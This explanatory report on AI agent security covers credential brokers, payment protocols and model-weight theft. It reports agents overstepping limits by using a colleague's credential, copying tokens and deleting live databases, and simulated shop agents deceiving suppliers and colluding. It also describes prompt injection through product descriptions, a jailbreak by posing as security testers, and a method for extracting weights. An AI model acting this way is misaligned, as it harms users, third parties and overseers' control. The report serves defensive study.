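The brokers in the table protect the secret to varying degrees, but none ties use of the secret to an operation the user has approved. The comparison favors SUDP, since its designers chose the criteria. They say that a "no" reflects a system's aims, not its quality. A broker with a "no" in the last three columns may still use fixed rules to refuse many harmful requests.

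SUDP works in four steps:

1. The agent sends its usual request, with a reference in place of the secret. The broker, which Yu and colleagues call the custodian, turns the request into a standard description, *o*, of what it would do. It also generates a random number, *r*, that expires within minutes and works only once.
2. The user's own device displays *o*. If the user approves, typically with a passkey (a login key kept on a phone or computer), the device signs the value β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means that the pieces are joined together. The label is a fixed piece of text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose.
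3. The broker calculates β again from the operation it is about to carry out and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the operation since the user saw it, the two values differ and the check fails. Nobody can submit the same approval again, because *r* has been used up.
4. The approval also supplies a key that unlocks the stored credential. The broker uses the credential and returns the result to the agent.

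An attacker who controls the agent can therefore only propose operations, and one who steals the broker's stored files can't use the credentials in them without the user's device. Yu and colleagues prove the four core properties mathematically, assuming that the cryptography is sound, the broker is honest and the description includes everything that affects what the service will do. If the description leaves out the recipient of a file, for example, the user's approval doesn't protect against a change of recipient.

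The protocol adds about 0.76 milliseconds of computing to each request, not counting the time the user spends reading and approving it, which is likely to be far longer. Yu and colleagues have not yet measured how much approval a realistic agent's work would require. They acknowledge that the broker will carry out a dangerous operation if the device displays it correctly and the user approves it. The protocol thus moves the decision from the broker to a person, who may be no better at spotting a harmful request.

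To reduce the burden, a user can approve a list of operations at once or issue a standing grant, which can be used any number of times until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest standing grants for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. An agent with such a grant still holds nothing it could use elsewhere. But if a malicious email misleads the agent, it can read every message the grant covers without asking again. A user who issues broad standing grants to avoid interruptions has something close to an ordinary broker.

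### What agents do when their own access fails

These designs address the case where an attacker has taken over the agent, but agents also sometimes misuse access on their own to help them finish a task. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, November 2026) reports how three recent models behaved when their own credential failed and a colleague's was accessible.

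Models often detect artificial tests and may behave differently in them, so Lim and Neo started with 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents from a public collection. They cut each session off at a natural point, and from there another AI model simulated the programmer and the computer's responses. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model continued all 100 sessions in three scenarios, for a total of 900 runs.

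In the credential scenario, the programmer asks the agent to upload its code and open a pull request, a proposal to add the code to a project. GitHub rejects the agent's credential, citing security concerns. A nearby file contains a named colleague's valid credential. The programmer never mentions this credential or suggests another way to finish the job, so a well-behaved agent would stop and ask.

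Each model used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of its 100 runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. With so few cases, chance could explain the differences between the models. In the most serious DeepSeek run, the agent noted that switching accounts "might be risky", then switched, opened the pull request in the colleague's name and switched back. The colleague objected to the agent using her account and asked whether it could close the pull request. The agent used her account again to close it.

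The rate among agents that had the opportunity must be higher than 1 to 6 percent, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential. Lim and Neo do not say how many. They built the scenario to tempt the agent, so the figures don't show how often agents misuse credentials in everyday work. The tests seem to have been realistic, since an automated judge could not reliably tell the continued sessions from the originals, and none of the models said outright that it was being tested. A human reviewer checked ten of the credential runs and agreed with the automated verdict on all ten.

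Telling an agent what not to do helps, but not always. In another scenario, a written prohibition stopped two models from overriding a file's write protection, but Kimi K3 still overrode it in 13 of 100 runs.

Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. A broker would have prevented this kind of overreach, because the agent would have had no tokens to copy. But a broker protects only the credentials that their owners put behind it. In the colleague scenario, hiding the agent's own credential would not have helped, because the colleague's was in an ordinary file. *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* (Lacsina, July 2026) reports a real case in which an experimental OpenAI agent used credentials exposed online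 to enter accounts at four outside services.

### Damage done with valid access

In several incidents from 2026, agents did serious damage with access that someone had given them. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent running in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) described how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov drew a lesson about the risk of giving an agent unlimited permissions.

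In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that another agent, a coding assistant, had leaked working passwords during a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the settings stored on the computer, including the passwords. It had also read entire configuration files in ten sessions, exposing access tokens for a personnel system.

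These press reports are incomplete. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it, though the headlines emphasize the agents' apologies and confessions. There is also no good estimate of how common such incidents are. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data-security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That count does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents were at work without causing damage.

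A broker could have prevented the password leak, because the assistant would have found only placeholders in the files it read. It would not have saved either database unless it had refused the delete command. The owner could not have relied on cutting off the agent in time, since the damage in the April case took nine seconds. A credential without permission to delete the live database would have prevented both deletions, even if the agent had been able to read it.

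### What remains after the agent is cut off

An agent that can use a credential without seeing it, as with a signing key, can't steal it for later use and can misuse it only until the owner closes the agent's session. The damage may still be permanent, for example if the agent deletes a database or emails a customer list to a stranger.

This advantage disappears if the permitted actions include creating new accounts or keys. Many services let a logged-in user create another access token or invite another person to the account. If the agent requests a new token through the broker, the broker will hand it the service's reply, which contains the token. The original credential is still secret, but the agent now has a different one that it can copy and use without the broker. Yu and colleagues warn more generally that a service's reply may contain "authority-amplified data". SUDP guarantees that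 the reply does not contain the stored secrets, but the rest of its contents depend on what the user approved.

DigiNotar's intruder similarly used a single permitted operation to get a certificate that still worked after the intruder lost access to the signing key. An owner whose agent can create credentials must, like DigiNotar, find and revoke every one of them. It is easier to refuse requests to create credentials, or to have the broker remove any new credential from the reply and put it in the vault.

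An agent that can upload code, as Claude can in Anthropic's service, may gain lasting access less obviously, without requesting a new key. If the company's servers later run that code automatically, they may use their own credentials. Closing the agent's session does not remove the code, so any harmful instructions in it can keep running until someone finds them.

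## What can an AI agent do with money it can spend only through an interface?

An AI agent can spend up to the limit the payment interface enforces, and it can commit its owner to contracts that don't count toward that limit. A credential broker can hide the card number from the agent, but the agent can still make bad purchases. In 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange by getting its staff to approve a fraudulent request.

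### How a payment is authorised

*Chip and Skim*, by Bond, Choudary and colleagues, describes what happens when a customer puts a chip card into a cash machine. The machine sends the chip the amount, the currency, the date and a number that should be unpredictable. The chip calculates a code from these details with a secret key that it shares with the bank that issued the card. The bank repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, it knows that the card's key produced the code it received. It then checks the PIN, the balance, whether the card has been reported stolen, and the result from its fraud software before it tells the machine to pay out.

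Someone with the card's code can only request a payment, which the bank can refuse. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether have no bank to refuse a transfer. Instead, a network of computers keeps a shared public record of who owns what, called a blockchain, and updates it when it receives a transfer signed with the owner's private key. The network checks the signature and the balance, but not whether someone tricked the owner into signing. A valid signature is therefore enough to move the money, and no one can reverse the transfer afterwards.

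A wallet is the program or device that holds the private key. An agent that can make a wallet sign anything can empty the wallet without seeing the key.

### Bybit

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, to about 21 February 2025. Bybit kept a large amount of Ether in a "cold" wallet, which is normally disconnected from the internet. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that at least three people had to approve any request to this wallet, using a web service called Safe{Wallet}.

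The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but they were approving a change to the smart contract, the program on the blockchain that controlled the money. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the attackers then used hidden functions in the replacement program to drain the wallet.

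The false display came from Safe. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* quotes a report by the security company Sygnia, which traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and had found no break-in at Bybit. The attackers appear to have got in through a Safe developer's computer, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).

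These findings explain the whole theft without a stolen key. The rightful signers made the signatures themselves, using keys in a hardware device that worked as intended. They could have caught the fraud by checking the request's full details on the device, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an investigator's view that they approved it without doing so. Requiring three signers added little protection because all three relied on the same compromised website.

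A limit on the size of each transfer might not have helped either, because the request changed who controlled the wallet rather than moving the money. The attackers needed nothing more from the victim after that one approval, as with DigiNotar's false certificate. Within days they had converted some of the money into Bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. The FBI could only publish a list of addresses and ask exchanges and other companies to block them.

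### Card payments collected in advance

Chip cards have a similar weakness, even though a bank checks each payment. In 2014 Bond and his colleagues described a "pre-play" attack, in which a criminal collects authorisation codes during brief access to the card and uses them later to make payments.

A bank refused to refund a Maltese customer, Mr Gambin, for four withdrawals from a cash machine in Majorca. In the machine's log, the "unpredictable" numbers rose steadily because part of each number was a counter that restarted every three minutes. The card industry's test had required only that four numbers in a row be different, so a counter could pass it.

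Suppose a criminal controls a shop's card terminal and can predict the numbers that a certain kind of cash machine will use tomorrow. While a customer waits for a purchase to go through, the terminal can collect a code from the card for each of those numbers. Bond and colleagues estimated that the usual thirty-second wait might be long enough to collect more than 100 codes. The criminal can use the codes at those machines the next day without the card.

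The key never leaves the chip, so the criminal gets codes for a limited number of payments and can't make more. The criminal has to fix the country, date and amount in advance, and also needs the PIN. If the bank rejects codes that are out of sequence, the owner's next genuine purchase makes the remaining codes worthless.

Even so, Bond and colleagues thought that a perfect copy of the card, key included, might not be much more powerful in practice than a pre-play card. Each card counts its transactions, so the copy's count would soon differ from the original's and expose the copy. In tests with their own cards, a cash machine could not have told the pre-play card from the real one.

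Even if a cash machine generates good random numbers, a criminal who controls its connection to the bank can replace the number it sends with an old one that matches a collected code. This works because the bank relies on a number that the machine chose. Bond and colleagues had seen a dispute in which a customer remembered one small purchase, but the bank had also recorded six large ones. The industry tightened its rules on random numbers in 2012, but had done nothing visible about this second flaw by the time Bond and colleagues published.

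### Designs for agents that pay

An agent's payment approvals could outlast its access in the same way, unless each approval expires quickly and works for only one purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to ensure this. Google published it in 2025 and released the current version in April 2026. Its developers are continuing the work through FIDO, an industry body that sets login standards.

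AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that the shopping agent may itself be an attacker, so it relies on mandates, signed records of what the user has authorised. One mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and another shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. If the user is present, they approve the final basket on a trusted screen that involves no language model. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of that basket, so nobody can use them to pay for a different one.

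If the user is away, the agent works from an "open" mandate that the user approved earlier. The mandate sets limits such as a budget, a list of payees and the cards the agent may use. The agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent from reusing one after a successful purchase, but a hijacked agent may ignore that rule, so the companies that check mandates need to enforce it too.

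The agent gets a payment credential only after these checks, and the merchant's payment processor must confirm that the credential belongs to that basket. Such a credential is worth much less to a thief than a card number, which works at any shop until the bank cancels it.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as proof of what the user authorised, which helps settle a dispute but does not prevent the payment. The paper also mentions x402, Coinbase's protocol for cryptocurrency payments. A cryptocurrency wallet can also apply a spending cap or a list of payees, but it must do so before signing, because nobody will check afterwards.

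### What independent tests found

AP2's signatures have resisted attack better than the agent's purchasing decisions have. An early attack study, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), concluded that mandates protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. The study ran only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes, so its evidence was thin.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined the newer version of AP2 and listed 48 threats, rating eight as high risk in at least one type of set-up. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. None of the attacks required a forged signature. An attacker can instead influence what the agent reads before anyone signs, for example through a product catalogue.

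Louck and colleagues measured how often this works. They ran AP2's sample software unchanged, with a dishonest merchant who controlled only the product descriptions. On the inexpensive Google models that the software uses by default, the agent followed instructions in those descriptions to fetch another customer's payment details in 90 percent of 50 trials. Instructions to alter the basket produced a corrupted but validly signed basket in 56 percent of 50 trials. These rates apply to a persistent attacker, because the researchers had improved the wording over three rounds. In the first round, the rates were 32 and 14 percent.

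In a third attack, the merchant gave no instruction and only made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. A successor to the default model then recommended the more expensive product in 73 percent of 90 trials. The rate ranged from 23 to 73 percent across seventeen Google models and was 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was about 1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which often checked with the merchant or suggested another product instead. A model can evidently resist the attack, but neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted whether it would.

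The user's limits stopped some kinds of damage completely and missed others. Louck and colleagues took successful attacks on 27 models and checked the resulting purchases against AP2's own tests for payees and amounts:

| Effect of the merchant's text | Purchases | Result of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A ceiling at the original price rejected all of them |
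| Agent picks a dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all of them, but a generous budget did not |
| Basket gains an extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The ceiling accepted all of them |

Limits only help if someone sets them. The sample agent for users who are present leaves the list of limits empty, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list is empty.

Louck and colleagues propose a further check that compares the basket with what the merchant originally displayed, which catches the extra items. They also propose replacing the customer's account details with a token that works once, for one merchant and one basket, so the agent can't ask for someone else's card. They found no such check for the false claim about a discontinued product, because the basket matches what the merchant displayed. Instead, they suggest asking the user to confirm whenever the agent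 picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This flagged all 68 manipulated baskets, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests where the user wanted a more expensive product and had stated no budget.

They recommend that users state a budget to avoid these interruptions, and argue that this doesn't weaken the protection. That seems too optimistic. Under their rule a budget counts as permission, so if the budget is $400, a merchant can steer the agent from a $300 product to a $390 one without the user being asked.

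A signed record can also be used against the person it is meant to protect. Mr Gambin's bank treated a valid card code as proof that he or his card had been at the machine. A manipulated AP2 purchase would leave equally good evidence that the user authorised it, and a bank might likewise treat that evidence as proof.

### Agents that ran real and simulated shops

Agents can lose money because they make mistakes, because people manipulate them, or because they choose to break the rules. Companies have tested all three by having agents run small shops. In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a shop in Anthropic's office. They later gave it a manager, a second Claude model named Seymour Cash.

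Mistakes were common and mostly cheap. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces a message in which Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55. A larger budget allows larger mistakes. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco under an agent called Luna, which had $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff and set prices, but it also placed large orders the shop didn't need, most famously for candles. The trade site article *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* put the shop's revenue at $2,000 at that stage.

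Andon Labs has since let models invent and run their own online businesses. The running list in its *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows losses from $18 to $503. The business with the largest loss printed funeral programmes and had made two sales.

Anthropic's staff manipulated the first version of Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The later version was profitable in most weeks because it had better tools and had to research prices first, but staff still tried to buy gold bars from it below market value, and one convinced it that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Adding a manager, Seymour Cash, did not help much. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, probably because it was the same model and had the same tendency to please people.

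Claudius could not pay for anything itself. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would check every purchase. This guarded against bad purchases, but Claudius could still give away goods by pricing them too low.

The clearest examples of deliberate misuse come from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 rankings in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

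All three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate deliveries. In an earlier contest between three other models, competing machines agreed on prices and then undercut one another, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

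A simulation that scores models on their final balance may encourage behaviour they would avoid with real suppliers. Some models also recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026; roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it's an exam and comes 12th"). The model remembered the research paper about the test, suspected its suppliers were fake and placed only small orders.

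A spending cap limits the first two kinds of loss, but it does not protect suppliers from an agent that cheats them. An agent that keeps goods without paying spends less than an honest one, so it is less likely to reach the cap.

### What a daily cap adds up to

Suppose a company runs 100 purchasing agents, caps each one at $200 a day and takes five days to notice a problem. The most it can lose in payments is

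100 agents × $200 a day × 5 days = $100,000.

The company may never have decided that it could afford to lose $100,000. One person might have set the $200 cap because it sounded modest, while another decided how many agents to run and a third how often to review the accounts. If the company notices on the first day, the maximum loss falls to $20,000. If it still takes five days to notice but all the agents share a cap of $2,000 a day, the maximum loss is $10,000.

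If the 100 agents use the same model and read the same product pages, one false claim could mislead most of them on the same day. A hundred human buyers would probably not all believe it.

The real loss could be smaller than $100,000, because the company can return or resell some of what the agents bought. It could also be larger. If the cap resets at midnight and the trouble starts a few minutes earlier, the five days span six calendar days, and the maximum rises to $120,000. Spending can also continue after the company cuts off the agents, through subscriptions that renew every month or payments approved for a later date.

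### Why the harm can exceed the money

A buyer can do far more damage with a purchase than the purchase costs. One agent with $200 a day could pay the $440 computing bill for the DROWN attack by its third day, and someone whose bank password was in the decrypted connection could lose far more than that. The 100 agents together could afford at least two of Fox Tempest's malware signatures every day.

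A spending cap doesn't block harmful purchases that fall within it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an agent with permission to spend less than $5 offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The same permission would have covered anything else on sale at that price, so a company that wants to prevent harmful purchases has to control what its agents buy as well as how much they spend.

Agents can also create debts without paying anything at the time. Luna's new employees were owed wages regardless of its daily spending limit. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be bought the following January, with the shop covering any rise in the market price. The contract would have cost nothing to sign, but the shop would have owed $400 if the market price had reached $1.65. The deal fell through only because a staff member pointed out that US law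 has banned onion futures trading since 1958.

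## What can be done with a model that can be run but not copied?

People who could only send requests to AI models have used them to break into companies, run fake dating apps and train rival models. None of them needed a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can see how customers use the model and cut off the ones who do harm, but it can't do either with a copy that someone else is running.

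### Why developers guard the weights

The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND, called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. The weights are the product of everything the developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing power, and a thief who copies them can use the result directly.

Many of the safeguards on a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, are separate from its weights. Developers use classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They also keep records of what accounts do and ban the worst offenders. Someone running a stolen copy can leave out all of these safeguards. The copy still has the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can weaken it with further training.

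A developer also can't disable a stolen copy of a model, because the copy runs without the developer's servers. By contrast, after thieves copied Microsoft's signing key, Microsoft could still set its servers to reject that key.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described how a developer can let people use an AI system at arm's length instead of giving them a copy. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that this works best when the system runs in the cloud rather than on the user's hardware. Banks had put their PIN keys in separate boxes for a similar reason.

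Keeping the weights on the developer's computers only helps if those computers are secure. RAND's report identifies 38 ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates which attacks are feasible for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. Another co-author, Sella Nevo, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years.

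Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company strengthened its protections against both misuse of the model and theft of its weights when it released Claude Opus 4. The announcement described early limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights of a large model take up far more space than the text of its answers, so an attempt to send them out should show up as unusual traffic, which the company can block. These limits protect against extraction but don't affect a customer who uses ordinary requests to do harm.

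Anthropic's promises about security have become less firm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which is meant to withstand most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one company paused alone, less careful competitors might take the lead.

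The October 2026 update of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for a broad set of security improvements. The company has built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and plans to run models in isolated environments soon. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. It describes its existing protections as strong against most attackers, but does not guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future ones.

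### What people have done with ordinary access

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

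People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, sometimes carrying out several operations a second. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, a difficulty that credential brokers also face. The hackers got around it by claiming to be security professionals testing defences and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate separately. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

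Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts as it found them. It could not have cut off someone running a stolen copy of the model this way. But the bans did not remove the hackers from their victims' networks, and there was evidence that the hackers had already given other teams lasting access.

Hackers have since used Claude on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection.

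Criminals thought to be affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In other intrusions, the criminals stole companies' keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack more organizations.

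A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as invented people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the whole scheme wasn't visible in any single conversation. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm while reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still answered in character.

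In biology, the same answer can be useful or dangerous depending on who receives it. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to study new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such cases, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common misuse is. It has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many other misusers it missed. It is also unclear how much of the damage the attackers would have done without Claude, since hackers were stealing data long before they had AI agents.

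For most of these attackers, a copy of the weights would probably have added little. They would no longer have risked a ban but would have needed expensive computers to run the model. They also didn't need the best model. Anthropic found the hackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and saw no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which are more capable but have stronger safeguards.

### Calculating weights from answers

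A customer can sometimes work out a model's weights from its answers, much as a dishonest programmer could work out a PIN from a device that answered only yes or no. Simple models are especially vulnerable. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, demonstrated the attack on services from BigML and Amazon that ran customers' models and charged for predictions.

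One common kind of model estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)).

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A customer who chooses the inputs and sees p gets one equation from each request. The unknowns are the d weights and the constant, so d + 1 well-chosen requests are enough to calculate them all. Suppose a model has one input, and an input of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and an input of 1 gives about 0.73. Then the constant must be 0 and the weight 1. The customer now has the whole model and doesn't need to pay for further predictions.

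The attack works because the service returns an exact probability. If it returns only a category, such as "will repay" or "won't repay", the attacker can't set up the equations. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker could still train a new model on the categories, but this was less effective.

A large language model is much harder to copy, because each answer depends on many layers of calculation. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer, the last. The earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, g. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every word or word fragment that could come next:

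s = W g.

The list of scores, s, may have tens of thousands of entries, but it is always a combination of the same h patterns, the columns of W. If h were 2, anyone who had collected two lists that were different enough could build every later list from those two. The attacker learns h from the number of lists needed before this becomes possible, and learns W from the lists themselves, though not completely, because different versions of the last two steps can produce identical scores.

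This cost less than $20 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Their values of h were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Carlini and colleagues also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, a larger model then in wide use, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

This attack extracted secret weights through an ordinary interface, but it did the owner limited harm. The last layer can't produce answers without the layers before it, and the same calculation doesn't reveal those earlier layers because they involve more than a single multiplication.

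### Copying the ability instead

A competitor can build a capable model without the original's weights. In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on them to answer similarly. The student has its own weights, which may be fewer and arranged differently. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

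Companies can also distil a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. They had exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

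Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The periods also differ, so the table doesn't rank the companies by how intensively they used Claude.

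Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies mostly used resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The September report says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept the answers for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. Some of them contained sensitive information, which reached Anthropic.

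Banning accounts worked less well against Alibaba than it might against a single hacker. When Anthropic shut down one group of nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind the accounts. It also gives users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training other models.

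Distillation is a form of misuse, because no weights leave the developer's computers. But the resulting student model has some of the same dangers as a stolen copy. The distiller can run it without the original's safeguards, and the original's developer can't switch it off. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could pass on general reasoning ability. A student could become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the collected answers contained little about those subjects.

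A stolen copy would be as capable as the original on the day of the theft. Distillation usually transfers only part of the ability, and the distiller still needs computing power to train the student model. When the developer releases a better model, the distiller also has to collect new answers to keep up.

### How much distillation explains

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their AI strategy (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The advisory says the Chinese government was probably aware of it. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained through distillation.

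At least one detail in the accusation can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The first version of R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but their list doesn't explain the original R1's success.

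Reuters found some independent evidence that distillation is common in China when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

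The main dispute is over how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

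We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved the companies' models, because a few thousand carefully chosen answers may help more than millions of ordinary ones. Anthropic says that its experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, which suggests that the companies had enough data for distillation to matter. To measure its contribution, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results.

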